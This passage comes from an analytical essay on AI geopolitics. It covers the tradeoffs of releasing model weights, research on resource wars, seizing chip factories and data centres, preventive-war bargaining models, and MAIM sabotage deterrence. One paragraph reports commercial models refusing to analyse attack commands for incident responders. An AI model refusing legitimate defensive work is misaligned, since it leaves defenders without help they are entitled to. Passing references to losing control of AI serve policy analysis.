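| Publish at once with safeguards | 43.6% |
| Defenders first, then publish | 31.3% |
| Keep control | 18.3% |
| Publish with minimal restrictions | 6.8% |

These shares are not probabilities, and they change a good deal with the assumptions. Permanent control was best in 7.7% of combinations when Commey used narrow ranges of assumptions and in 32.3% when he used wide ones. Within the original ranges, it was best in 2.5% of combinations in the quarter with the lowest opportunistic misuse and 38.2% in the quarter with the highest. His model also has no contest, since each group looks for a substitute regardless of what the others spend, so it leaves out any saving on theft and defence.

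One recent incident supports his concern for defenders. After the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, the company's staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, which refused to handle the attack commands. They completed the analysis, which covered more than 17,000 recorded events, by running an open-weight model, GLM 5.2, on their own machines. Sellers could address this problem by loosening restrictions for identified emergency teams, so the incident supports publishing weights less strongly than it might seem to.

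*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) casts more doubt on the idea that equal access helps defenders. It finds that their welfare depends on being ahead of attackers, so if both sides get the same model, defenders must keep working just to hold their position, while early access gives them an advantage. Commey's defenders do better from a release partly because he assumes that many more of them take part.

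A head start is useful only if defenders finish their repairs in time. In Commey's model, the chance that a defender does so before adversaries find a substitute and before publication is

(μ / (μ + λ)) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)),

where μ is now the yearly rate at which defenders put protection in place, λ is the adversaries' rate and τ is the length of the head start in years. With his baseline μ of 2.5, an average repair takes about five months. A head start of 1.72 years then succeeds 72% of the time, but one of two months, about as long as Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, succeeds only 32% of the time. The organisations that Anthropic chose may well have worked faster than that.

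One objection to wider access is that it spreads the means of harm. This objection is strongest where defence is slow and a single attacker can do enormous damage, as with help in making a biological weapon. No plausible saving on espionage would justify publishing such a capability. The objection is weaker for finding ordinary software flaws, which defenders can repair and capable states can probably find anyway. For capabilities between these extremes, a developer can reduce a rival government's incentive to steal the weights by selling it dependable access, without making the weights available to every criminal.

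## What an attacker could gain by seizing AI assets

A spy can copy a model's weights, but not a chip, a factory or an engineer. A state that can't buy or hire those has to make its own, do without, or take them by force. Economists and political scientists have studied which resources people fight over, focusing mostly on oil, minerals and crops. Their findings help show which AI assets an army might want to capture and which it could only destroy.

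### Coffee and oil in Colombia

Colombia's civil war began in the 1960s as a communist insurgency, and right-wing paramilitary groups joined later. *Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict* (Dube and Vargas, 2013) tracks violence in more than 950 Colombian municipalities from 1988 to 2005. Coffee and oil were the country's two largest exports at the start of that period. The paper examines whether violence changed more in places that produced coffee or oil than in those that did not when the world price of that commodity moved.

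Violence increased when coffee prices fell and when oil prices rose. Coffee prices fell by 68% between 1997 and 2003, which led to 18% more guerrilla attacks, 31% more paramilitary attacks and 14% more war deaths in the average coffee-growing municipality, relative to areas without coffee. Oil prices rose by 137% between 1998 and 2005, which led to 14% more paramilitary attacks in the average oil municipality.

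Dube and Vargas attribute the difference to how much labour each good needs. Coffee needs many workers, so when its price fell, wages and working hours fell too, and a farm worker gave up less by joining an armed group. Oil needs few workers, so a higher price raised wages little, but it brought town governments more royalties, which armed groups could take. In one case, the mayors of six oil towns gave a paramilitary group control of more than half their budgets.

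In an earlier draft, Dube and Vargas (2008) set out a model of this choice, which they took from Ernesto and Pedro Dal Bó. Out of L workers, F become fighters and steal a share S of everyone's income. Let w be the wage and R the income of people who own capital, such as oil wells. A fighter and a worker must end up earning the same, or people would switch from one to the other:

(S / F) × [R + w(L − F)] = (1 − S)w, which simplifies to S(R + wL) / F = w.

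Suppose there are 100 workers, the wage is 1, owners of capital earn 50, and F fighters can steal a share 0.02√F of total income. Then nine people fight. If an oil boom doubles the owners' income to 100, the number of fighters rises to 16, because there is more to steal and the wage hasn't changed. If a coffee boom doubles the wage instead, the number of fighters falls to about six.

In the Colombian data, higher prices for sugar, bananas, palm oil and tobacco reduced conflict, as they did for coffee, while higher prices for coal and gold increased it, as they did for oil. *Do Commodity Price Shocks Cause Armed Conflict?* (Blair, Christensen and Rudkin, 2021) combined 46 natural experiments and found a similar split. Price changes had no effect on average, but higher crop prices reduced conflict and higher oil prices increased it. These opposing effects may also partly explain why *A meta-analysis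 of natural resources and conflict* (O'Brochta, 2019) found no overall relationship across 69 studies.

AI resembles oil in that a data centre worth billions of dollars employs few people. If AI also lowered wages while enriching the owners of chips, the model would predict more fighting. But the model describes poor labourers joining militias where the state is weak, so it applies poorly to a data centre in Virginia and better to one in a country where armed groups already live off oil revenue.

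### Oil near a border

Wars between states involve different calculations from a coffee picker's decision whether to fight. *The Geography of Inter-State Resource Wars* (Caselli, Morelli and Rohner, working paper 2013, journal article 2015) examines how the location of oil affects these wars. In its model, a war moves the border by an uncertain distance, and any oil field that ends up on the other side changes hands. Oil near the border is easier for an army to reach than oil far inland, so it should tempt a neighbour more.

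They tested this using data from 1946 to 2008 on 606 pairs of countries that share a border or lie within 400 miles of each other by sea. They counted a pair as in conflict in any year when one country used force against the other, including blockades and clashes as well as wars.

| Where the oil is | Chance of conflict in a given year |
|---|---|
| Neither country has any | 3.1% |
| One country has oil, right at the border | 11.6% |
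| One country has oil, as far away as possible | about the same as with no oil |
| Both have oil, one at the border and one as far away as possible | 8.6% |
| Both have oil, at the same middling distance | 4.1% |

These estimates mostly compare one country's relations with its different neighbours, so they don't just reflect some countries being more warlike than others. They also hold for oil discovered after the border was fixed. But when Caselli and colleagues followed each pair of countries over time, most of the effects lost statistical significance, because few pairs had a relevant discovery or a change of border. The link between oil near a border and conflict is therefore well supported, though its size is less certain. Borders moved in only 0.4% of the observations, so most of these conflicts transferred no oil.

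The locations of advanced chip factories would look alarming on this theory. Most of the best ones are on Taiwan's west coast, across a strait about 100 miles wide from China, which has nothing equal to them. Whether the comparison with oil fields holds depends on how well a factory works for a new owner. A new owner can run an oil field fairly easily.

### What a few people can carry away

Researchers call a resource lootable if a small group can carry it off and sell it without much equipment. Diamonds in river gravel are lootable because one person can dig them out with a shovel and a sieve, whereas oil under the sea is not lootable. Oil on land is somewhere in between. Thieves drilled so many holes in Colombia's main pipeline that people called it "the flute". Blair and colleagues found that higher prices for lootable minerals dug by hand provoke conflict, even though digging them takes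 a lot of labour.

Weights are extremely lootable if a thief can read them, since a terabyte fits on a pocket-sized disk. Chips are also lootable because they are valuable for their weight. A server with eight H200 chips weighs about 130 kilograms, roughly the same as a barrel of oil. At the earlier price of $40,000 per chip, including its share of the server, it costs $320,000, or 4,000 times as much as an $80 barrel. Export controls make chips more attractive to thieves, because buyers who can't get them legally will pay extra.

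The equipment in a chip factory is at the other extreme. One of ASML's extreme ultraviolet lithography machines weighs more than 150 tonnes and travels in about 40 freight containers, and specialists have to reassemble it on arrival. To use one, an attacker has to hold the factory and probably the country around it.

### Can a conqueror make an industrial country pay?

In *Does Conquest Pay?*, Liberman (1996) studied five occupations of industrial societies, including Nazi rule in western Europe and the Soviet empire in eastern Europe, and concluded that a ruthless invader can profit by forcing a defeated population to work for it. Many scholars had thought that strikes, sabotage and rebellion would make occupying a modern country unprofitable. But rich countries offer more to take, cameras and databases make resistance easier to detect, and people who no longer farm can be made to choose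 between working and starving.

His claim is narrower than the title suggests. According to the Times Higher Education review of the book, *Vassals can be good for you*, he argues that conquest pays only "in the limited sense" that invaders can exploit the economies they seize. He leaves out the cost of winning the war and of any sanctions that follow, and accepts that conquest usually loses money once those are included.

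*The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest* (Brooks 1999) raises two objections to Liberman's evidence. First, Liberman could study only countries that an invader had managed to conquer, and a population that gives in quickly may also be easier to exploit afterwards. His sample therefore includes France in 1940 but not Britain, which might have resisted an occupation fiercely. Second, his only case from after 1945, Soviet control of eastern Europe, is also his weakest. The Soviet premier was shocked to learn in 1988 that subsidies to the eastern European allies were costing $17 billion a year.

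Brooks then argues that conquest yields less in the most advanced economies even if nobody resists. Skilled people are the most likely to escape, and machines lose much of their value without the workers who know them. Investors will not risk money on new ideas where a conqueror might confiscate the profits. An occupier also has trouble supervising mental work, because it is hard to tell whether a researcher who looks idle is shirking or thinking about a problem.

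Production has also spread across borders. A conqueror that captures a car transmission factory still needs engines and body panels from other countries to make cars. It can build new plants for the missing parts, convert old ones or buy the parts abroad, all of which cost money. It could instead sell the transmissions, but foreign carmakers will look for a safer supplier and stop investing in the captured plant, so it soon becomes outdated.

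Brooks admits that none of these arguments is decisive alone, and several concern the long run. A state at war may care more about what it can extract in the next two years, as Germany did in occupied France. Brooks's supply-chain argument is the strongest for AI because it applies from the first day of an occupation.

### Five minutes after the army arrives

Suppose troops have just taken one of three buildings, with little damage.

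| Building | What they hold | What they still need | What the owner has lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre | Chips, and perhaps readable weights | Electricity, cooling, passwords and spare parts | Computing power, but probably not the model |
| Chip factory | Machines and half-finished chips | Foreign parts and chemicals, chip designs and engineers | The factory's entire output |
| AI laboratory | Computers and whoever did not get away | Researchers willing to work, and chips | The captured researchers' labour |

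Attackers who seize a data centre may find no usable weights. The chips' working memory loses its contents soon after the power goes off, and the copies on disk are useless without their encryption keys, which the owner can keep elsewhere. Brooks recounts a similar case from Kuwait in 1990, when Iraqi troops ransacked the banks' computers and found that the money had already been transferred out electronically. An army is a poor way to steal weights because its arrival warns the owner. A surprise raid with help from an insider might do better, but the raiders would still have to secure the machines before the owner cut the power.

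The chips would be valuable to an attacker, though not hugely so by the standards of war. A data centre with 100,000 H200s contains about $4 billion of chips and servers, less than half of 1% of what the United States spends on its armed forces in a year. It would make no sense for a government that could buy the chips to invade a country for them. A government under an embargo would value them more, but it would have to either keep supplying 140 megawatts of electricity to a site that its enemy could bomb or move 12,500 servers out under fire.

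The government of the country where a data centre stands could seize it much more easily than a foreign attacker could, because it already controls the police and the electricity supply and would not have to invade. Many oil-producing states nationalised foreign companies' fields in the 1970s. A government that did the same with chips would have trouble getting the next generation, and chips lose their value much faster than oil fields do. That discourages confiscation by a government that expects to keep importing chips, so the temptation is greatest for one that expects to be cut off anyway.

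A captured chip factory is likely to stop working. It depends on Dutch machines that need regular servicing, Japanese chemicals, designs that belong to its customers, and staff who know how to keep hundreds of processes within tight limits. Suppose that making a chip takes 1,000 steps and that a fault at any step ruins it. If each step works 99.99% of the time, about 90% of the chips are good. At 99.9% only 37% are good, and at 99% almost none are. Real factories can repair some faults, so this exaggerates the problem, but a modest loss of skill at every step could still ruin most of the output.

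Russia's seizure of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine is a rough parallel. Russian troops captured the plant, Europe's largest, in March 2022, with its six reactors intact and many of its staff still there. By that September, none of the reactors was generating electricity. A leading chip factory is harder to run than a power station and needs more deliveries from abroad.

Troops who seize a laboratory could capture its researchers if they move quickly enough. The Soviet Union took many German scientists to its own territory after the Second World War and got useful work out of them, so coercion can succeed with small groups. But the researchers would need chips and data, and their colleagues abroad would continue working without them. Brooks's point about supervision also applies, because a reluctant researcher can choose slightly worse experiments for months before anyone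 notices.

AI itself may weaken that last obstacle. Liberman thought that cameras and databases helped occupiers, and a model that reads every message and checks every experiment would help them more. If models come to do most of the research, an invader would need fewer researchers. It would need readable weights and enough chips to run them, and a captured data centre could supply both if the owner failed to erase the weights in time. Brooks's case is strong where AI depends on people and foreign suppliers, but it would weaken if much of their knowledge ended up in one model's weights.

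### Does Taiwan's chip industry protect it?

People disagree about whether Taiwan's 90% share of the most advanced logic chips deters an invasion or encourages one. Craig Addison, a journalist, popularised the phrase "silicon shield" around 2000 for the idea that the industry protects the island. An invasion would cut off chips that China also needs and give the United States a strong reason to intervene. Others fear the factories make Taiwan a more tempting target. In 2022 Chen Wenling, the chief economist of a Chinese government-backed research group, said that China should seize TSMC, Taiwan's main chipmaker, if the West imposed sanctions on China like those on Russia.

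Mark Liu, TSMC's chairman at the time, responded to such ideas that same year by telling CNN that nobody could control the company by force. Its factories need a constant connection to suppliers in Europe, Japan and America, he said, and could not operate after an invasion. He had an interest in discouraging an attack, but his claim fits what outsiders know about how chips are made. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML and TSMC could also remotely disable the most advanced machines. China would capture buildings, some useful equipment to study, and perhaps engineers whom it could pay or coerce. These might help its own industry over many years, but they would not give it a working supply of the best chips soon after an invasion.

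The case for a shield has a different weakness. It assumes that China would lose a great deal if the factories stopped, but American export controls reduce that loss by keeping the best AI chips from Chinese companies. Suppose the factories' destruction would cost China 100 and the United States 150. Under Joseph Grieco's formula from the discussion of leads, China's satisfaction would be −100 + 50k, where k is how much it cares about the gap between the two countries' losses, so it would prefer the factories intact unless k were above 2. If export controls had already cut China's loss to 50, its satisfaction would be −50 + 100k, and it would prefer the factories destroyed if k were above 0.5. These numbers are invented, and China still buys many ordinary chips from Taiwan, but shutting China out of the industry does seem to weaken the shield.

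In 2021, the American scholars Jared McKinney and Peter Harris proposed that Taiwan threaten to destroy its own chip factories if China invaded. This would remove any remaining hope of capturing them. But China might not believe the threat, because carrying it out would ruin Taiwan's economy. The threat also adds little if the factories would stop working after an invasion anyway.

Both sides of this argument probably give chips too much weight. China claimed Taiwan for decades before TSMC was founded in 1987, and its reasons are mainly political. A government that would fight for the island even if it had no chip factories is not invading to get them, though the economic damage may still deter it. The industry therefore mainly affects how much economic damage an invasion would do to everyone. The damage to the United States should shrink as TSMC makes more advanced chips in Arizona, which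 would weaken one American reason to defend the island.

### Easier to destroy than to capture

In *AI Governance*, a research agenda, Dafoe (2018) asks whether AI will produce "destruction-biased" technologies, meaning ones that make it "relatively easy to destroy value (but potentially hard to capture value)". He was asking about what AI might be able to do, but the same question applies to the buildings that AI depends on.

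Chip factories are much easier to disable than to seize and use. An attacker who could never run one could still shut it down by cutting its power or damaging its machines, many of which would take years to replace. Data centres are also easier to disable than to use, but the difference is smaller because some of the chips would still work if an attacker captured them. Suppose drones cost $50,000 each, one in 100 gets past the defences, and each one that does destroys a tenth of a $4 billion data centre. The attacker then spends $5 million to destroy $400 million worth of equipment that would take an army to capture.

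Such attacks have already happened. In March 2026, during the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, Amazon reported that drones had directly struck two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and that another strike had damaged a site in Bahrain. It described structural damage, power loss and water damage from firefighting, and urged customers to move their work to other regions. Customers with copies elsewhere could carry on, but the damaged machines were out of use. The sites rented out general computing, so the strikes are evidence of how exposed large data centres are, but only weak evidence about whether anyone would start a war over AI.

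An owner can reduce the danger of seizure by spreading chips over many sites. This works better for serving customers than for training, which needs its chips close together. The sites that matter most for building the next model may therefore be the hardest to protect.

Weights, by contrast, are easier to steal than to destroy. If an owner keeps copies at five sites and an attacker has an even chance of destroying each one, independently of the others, the chance of losing them all is about 3%. But if each site also has an independent 5% chance of leaking the weights, keeping five copies instead of one raises the chance of theft from 5% to about 23%. Owners should therefore keep fewer copies if they fear theft more than destruction. Encrypting the backups and storing the keys separately eases this tradeoff, as long as the keys also survive an attack.

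## When fear of a rival's lead could cause war

A state that could gain little by capturing a rival's data centres might still bomb them to stop the rival from getting ahead. A war begun for this reason is a preventive war, in which one side fights now because it expects to be weaker later. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why sensible governments would fight at all. Because war kills people and destroys property, both sides would do better to agree beforehand on roughly the division that a war would produce.

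In his illustration, two people have $100 to divide. They can fight over it instead, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 on average to each person, so both prefer any split that leaves each of them with more than $30. More generally, let p be state A's chance of winning a war against state B, and let c_A and c_B be what the war would cost them, as shares of the prize. Unless the states enjoy gambling, both prefer peace if A's share is between

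p − c_A and p + c_B.

Fearon calls the set of divisions that both sides prefer to war the bargaining range. If A would win a war 60% of the time and each side would lose the equivalent of 10% of the disputed good's value by fighting, both sides prefer any division that gives A between 50% and 70%. The range widens as these losses grow.

### Three ways for a bargain to fail

The first is private information. If both people in the example felt sure of winning, each would value the fight at $80, so no split of $100 could satisfy both. States in this position could try to correct each other's estimates, but a weak state gains by pretending to be strong, so its rival has reason to doubt what it says. AI makes this worse because outsiders who can count data centres still cannot see what the models inside can do, and a state that has found a flaw in an enemy's command system cannot prove it without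 helping the enemy to repair it.

A commitment problem arises when both sides would prefer a bargain to war, but one of them would later have reason to break the bargain. No court or police force can make a powerful state keep its word.

The third possibility is that the two sides cannot divide what they want. Fearon doubts that this often causes wars, because states can pay each other, trade one issue for another or draw lots, as Mafia bosses have done with construction contracts. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) argues that war over something indivisible is like a lottery that also harms both sides, so both would prefer to draw lots with the same odds and avoid the fighting. They may still fight because the loser of the draw might refuse to hand over the prize, which is again a commitment problem.

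Powell's point applies to a lead in AI. Two states cannot both hold the lead, but they can share the income and influence it brings, so a lead being rivalrous does not by itself make war likely. The lead becomes dangerous if the other state cannot trust the leader to keep sharing these benefits.

### A two-period example

Suppose two states divide a prize of 1 in each of two periods. If they fight in the first period, the winner takes both prizes. One state's chance of winning a war rises from p₁ in the first period to p₂ in the second.

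By fighting at once, the declining state can expect 2(1 − p₁). If it waits, the most the rising state can give it in the first period is the whole prize, 1. In the second period the rising state can demand p₂, because it could expect that much from a war, which leaves 1 − p₂. Peace is therefore worth at most 2 − p₂ to the declining state, and it fights if

2(1 − p₁) > 2 − p₂, or p₂ > 2p₁.

| Rising state's chance of winning | Declining state's payoff from war now | Its best payoff from peace | Result |
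|---|---|---|---|
| Rises from 0.3 to 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.5 | Peace |
| Rises from 0.3 to 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.1 | War |

In the second case, the rising state could prevent war by giving up the whole first prize and 0.4 of the second. But once its chance of winning is 0.9, it has no reason to leave its rival more than 0.1, and both sides know this beforehand. The declining state fights to avoid the peace terms it would later have to accept. As Fearon stresses, it doesn't have to expect an attack.

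The example assumes that each government acts as one person, knows the odds and values both periods equally. It also assumes that a war settles matters for good and costs nothing, which is the least realistic assumption. If war destroys a share d of everything still to be divided, the same steps give

p₂ > 2p₁ + d / (1 − d).

Suppose the rising state's chance of winning a war will grow from 0.3 to 0.9, and let d be the share of the prize that war would destroy. When d is 0.2, the declining state fights if its rival's chance will rise above 0.85, so the rise to 0.9 brings war. When d is 0.25, the threshold is 0.93 and the declining state accepts peace. When d is 0.5 or more, no rise is large enough to cause war.

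A full nuclear war would destroy far more than half, so a nuclear-armed state would attack only if it expected a more limited war. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, suggest that it might hope to limit the war by using cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even small nuclear weapons. It might also think that submission would be worse than losing the prize. Both beliefs make war more likely than the formula implies, and the belief that the war would stay limited could be badly mistaken.

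### Fast shifts are more dangerous than slow ones

Powell finds that large, rapid shifts in power are behind several kinds of war that scholars had treated separately. In his version with many periods, and with states that care about the future nearly as much as the present, bargaining breaks down when

Δ(1 − d) > d,

where Δ is the rise in one side's chance of winning from one period to the next. If war destroys a fifth of the prize, Δ has to exceed 0.25. A rise of 0.6 in a single step meets this condition, but four steps of 0.15 do not.

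A step here is the time the two states need to strike a new bargain. If a lead grows over ten years, diplomats can adjust the terms many times. If AI that does AI research produced the same lead in a few months, they might be able to adjust the terms only once, or not at all.

History gives the theory some support. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's judgement that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 "started as a preventive war". German leaders in 1914 feared the growth of Russian power, though Fearon thinks this fear made them more willing to risk war and was not the only cause. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that conditions like Fearon's are necessary for war but not sufficient, so explaining a particular war is like explaining why a coin came up heads. The formulas are therefore more useful for showing what raises the danger of war than for predicting when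 one will start.

### If the lead spreads

Excludability affects p₂. Let g be the rise in the leader's chance of winning if it keeps its AI to itself, and f the fraction of that gain which its rival cancels by copying, buying or rediscovering the technology. Then

p₂ = p₁ + g(1 − f).

With p₁ at 0.3 and g at 0.6, and leaving out the cost of war, the declining state fights only if f, the share of the leader's gain it expects to match, is below 0.5. A rival that expects to match half of the gain can wait. Secret weights, secret methods and chip embargoes all lower f, so the better they work, the more reason a rival has to act before the leader pulls ahead.

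Copying can also create a declining state. Consider a leader that would win 80% of the time today, facing a follower that could catch up by theft and imitation. The follower's chance of winning would rise from 20% to 50%, and the leader would now be the one tempted to fight. This temptation is weaker than the earlier one, since a war would remove it by destroying a tenth of the prize, rather than almost a quarter. Still, easy copying makes war less likely only if it keeps the two sides' relative strength from changing quickly.

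### What oil wars add

In these examples, power shifts regardless of what the two sides trade. *A Dynamic Theory of Resource Wars* (Acemoglu, Golosov and colleagues, 2012) studies a case in which trade itself changes the temptation to fight. One country sells a limited resource, such as oil, to another that can arm and invade. If the buyer invades, it captures part of what is left in the ground, and the war destroys the rest.

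The result depends on how strongly buyers respond to price. If the elasticity of demand is 0.5, halving the quantity quadruples the price and doubles the total value. If the elasticity is 2, halving the quantity reduces the total value by about 30%. Estimates for oil are below 1, so the reward for invading grows as the oil runs down.

Competing oil companies make war more likely because each ignores how its own pumping affects the invader's incentive to attack. If they expect an invasion, they pump faster to sell the oil before they lose it, which brings the invasion closer. The seller's government can sometimes prevent war by slowing extraction, but government control can also cause one. If the government resets the terms of trade each year, the buyer has to stay armed to get good terms, and it may prefer one war to arming forever.

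Powell finds the same reasoning in a letter that President Eisenhower wrote in 1953. Eisenhower feared that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely "would either drive us to war—or into some form of dictatorial government". For example, a state that gets half of a yearly prize of 1 and spends 0.2 a year on deterrence keeps 0.3 a year. If it had an even chance of eliminating its rival in a war that destroyed a fifth of the prize, war would be worth 0.4 a year, so it would gain by attacking. If it spent only 0.05 a year on deterrence, peace would be worth 0.45 a year, and it would not attack.

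Scarcity of this kind fits AI poorly, because weights never run out and factories make more chips every year. Private companies' neglect of the danger of war fits much better, since a developer that hurries ahead does not pay for the added risk that a foreign government will attack its country. Like the oil companies, developers that expect a treaty or sabotage to stop them also have a reason to hurry. A government that keeps changing its chip export terms gives its customers a reason to keep some means of coercion ready.

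### Peace through the threat of sabotage

Earlier in 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, proposed a way to keep the peace. They expect that any great power would threaten to sabotage a rival's attempt to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental work. The sabotage would be by hacking or, if necessary, bombing. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. In the two-period example, each side's ability to wreck the other's project keeps p₂ low.

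Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that such projects are vulnerable because their data centres are too large and hot to bury easily, security at most laboratories is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of chips for months or years. They want rivals to discuss which activities would provoke sabotage, agree on responses that escalate from mild to severe, and accept inspection.

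MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff of the Cold War, but AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* points out that MAIM does not rest on a threat to retaliate. Hendrycks and Khoja agree and compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. A state would act before its rival's project succeeded, so it would not have to survive a first strike or work out who had attacked it before responding.

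Critics doubt that a state could detect dangerous projects in time without mistaking harmless ones for them. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility is a danger in any race to superintelligence, and that inspection would reduce it. This is true, but a policy of sabotage makes mistakes more serious. If one project in 50 is dangerous, and intelligence services flag 90% of the dangerous projects and 10% of the harmless ones, about 84% of flagged projects are harmless.

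A second difficulty is choosing the threshold for intervention. According to MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, the plan assumes there is a level of progress that other states can observe and interrupt early enough to prevent smarter-than-human AI. Hendrycks and Khoja propose fully autonomous AI research as the threshold. David Abecassis objects that such research might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too quickly for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give months or years, that states could choose an earlier threshold, and that even vague thresholds can deter. For example, American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying exactly how destructive, and nobody has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid.

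The comparison with the power grid is weak on one point. Everyone would notice a national blackout, but research becomes automated gradually. AI already writes most of the code at leading laboratories, and outsiders could not easily tell when people had stopped making the important decisions.

The threat of sabotage might also fail to deter. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND argue that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it may as well continue. If sabotage succeeds 80% of the time, a project that costs K and would be worth V is still worth attempting when 0.2V is greater than K. A state that expects its project to let it dominate the world would put V very high. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats would still help, because the rival would have to spend money on protection and might choose less risky methods. This is a reasonable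 argument that threats would delay a rival, which is a weaker claim than that they would deter it.

Sabotage could also escalate. Fearon compares two states that can each gain by striking first to gunslingers who would rather live in peace but dare not turn their backs. If A wins with probability p_f when it strikes first and p_s when it strikes second, no peaceful division is safe from both sides' temptation to attack when

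p_f − p_s > c_A + c_B.

Cyberattacks are cheap and deniable, so an attacker would lose little, and exposed data centres could tempt both sides to strike first. Fearon thinks first-strike advantages seldom cause wars on their own, and notes that even the leaders of 1914 did not reason purely in terms of them. But such advantages would make any other dispute over AI harder to settle.

Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, is another sceptic. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, he and Oscar Delaney question whether either the United States or China could gain a decisive advantage when they are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that automated research could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one. If the sceptics are right, MAIM is less likely to work but also less necessary, because a rival that will soon catch up has little reason to attack.

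### Can theft take the place of war?

Katzke and Futerman direct their argument at people who want the United States to race to superintelligence. Those people assume that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. If both assumptions hold, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their own survival and would have reason to spy on it or attack it. The United States could avoid this danger only if its rivals did not grasp what was at stake, the project stayed secret, or the rivals thought they could win the race themselves.

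Good spies could give a rival reason to hold that last belief, so blocking espionage might make military action more attractive. Hendrycks and Khoja similarly argue that countries with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting or stealing the best models.

The two-period example can test this. Let q be the chance that the declining state's spies succeed, and let f be the fraction of the leader's gain that a successful theft cancels. If the leader rises from 0.3 to 0.9, war now is worth 1.4 to the declining state, and peace with espionage is worth 1.1 + 0.6qf. The state prefers espionage if qf is at least 0.5.

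| Declining state's position | q | f | qf | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good spies and plenty of chips | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 | Theft |
| The leader improves its security | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.28 | War |
| Good spies but few chips | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.32 | War |

The probabilities are invented, and the table leaves out the cost of war. A war that destroyed a quarter of the prize would rule out an attack in every row. But the last row shows why theft alone may not reassure a state under a chip embargo, since the state could steal a model and still be unable to run enough copies of it.

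Theft is also no substitute for an attack when a state wants to stop its rival from having something. When Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, Israel was already widely believed to have nuclear weapons, so stealing Iraq's designs would not have helped it. Similarly, a government that fears its rival will lose control of an AI system would be no safer with a copy of it.

The early Cold War fits the idea of substitution better. Soviet spies obtained the design of the American plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, was close to a copy. The Soviet Union did not have to choose between war and permanent inferiority. But it had just lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War and might not have attacked even without the stolen design, so this is weak evidence that theft prevented a war. The theft also made the United States the declining state, and Eisenhower's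 letter shows that an American president considered striking first.

A state that has chips, fears falling behind and expects its spies to succeed repeatedly can steal model weights instead of going to war. A government that tightens security therefore has a reason to offer its rivals some other way to keep up. This doesn't justify leaving weights unguarded, because criminals would benefit too.

### What transparency can and cannot fix

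Inspections and shared information address the first bargaining failure Fearon describes. If a state can see that its rival's new data centre mostly serves office workers, it is less likely to bomb the centre by mistake. But inspectors may also learn where to aim or what to steal, so the inspected side will want them to see as little as possible.

More information does not always make peace more likely. In the two-period example, both sides know everything and still fight. Powell describes how Britain made concessions to Hitler while it was unsure what he wanted, and went to war after becoming more confident that it could not satisfy him. An inspection that revealed a huge, growing lead could also lead to war.

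Fearon distinguishes disagreements caused by private information from those in which analysts have the same facts but reach different conclusions because the world is complicated. Some disagreements about AI are of the second kind. Experts who read the same papers already disagree about whether an AI lead would be decisive, and opening the data centres would not settle that.

### Making a promise credible

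Solving the commitment problem requires either keeping p₂ low or guaranteeing the declining state a share that the leader cannot take back. The guarantee must be in place before the leader gains its advantage, and an ordinary promise is not enough because a dominant state could ignore it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think preventive war is most plausible when a state cannot credibly rule out using its AI to dominate others.

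Verified limits on compute could keep p₂ down. In the example, holding the rising state's chance of winning to 0.6 would be enough. Chips are easier to limit than weights because inspectors can count chips and nobody can copy them. Katzke and Futerman argue that a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy. That seems doubtful, since companies build the frontier models and use the same kinds of chip to train them and to serve customers.

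A fixed limit would also loosen over time. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues give an average estimate that methods improve sixfold a year. After two years at that rate, a training run of 10²⁶ operations could produce what would have taken 3.6 × 10²⁷ at the start. The parties would have to keep lowering the limit, and they could disagree over each revision.

Sharing benefits works only if the recipient can rely on them. The declining state in the example needs 0.4 of the second prize, and a leader that provides it as cash or rented access can stop at any time. Fearon points out that a rising state may gain by giving away some sources of its strength, because this can prevent an attack. European powers once did something similar when a state that gained territory let its rivals gain some too. A leader in AI could let its rival own and run many chips on the rival's soil.

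The recipient might then use its new strength to demand more. Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few small islands in 1939 partly because it expected further demands, and the two countries went to war. But Powell describes a result of Fearon's in which the two sides can keep adjusting without fighting if each concession changes the odds of victory only slightly. A sudden jump in those odds can cause war, and in Powell's version the jump has to be at least d / (1 − d) to guarantee it. Weights arrive all at once, whereas chips can be handed over a few thousand at a time, so giving away weights risks a larger jump unless the recipient has too few chips to make much use of the weights.

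A developer could also train its AI to refuse to help overpower other countries. A rival would have to check that the training had worked and that nobody could secretly reverse it. No current method of inspecting models could give a hostile government that much confidence.

### When a joint pause suits both sides

States could also agree not to build the technology that would shift power. Roussel and colleagues (May 2026) model when two self-interested states would pause work on superintelligence. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − W, and losing control of the AI does harm C to both sides. Racing improves a state's odds of winning, but a state that races and wins faces a 15% risk of disaster. The table shows the values of C at which a state prefers to pause, calculated from their formulas with moderate uncertainty about who would win (σ = 0.2 in their notation).

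| State | Pauses if the other pauses | Pauses even if the other races |
|---|---|---|
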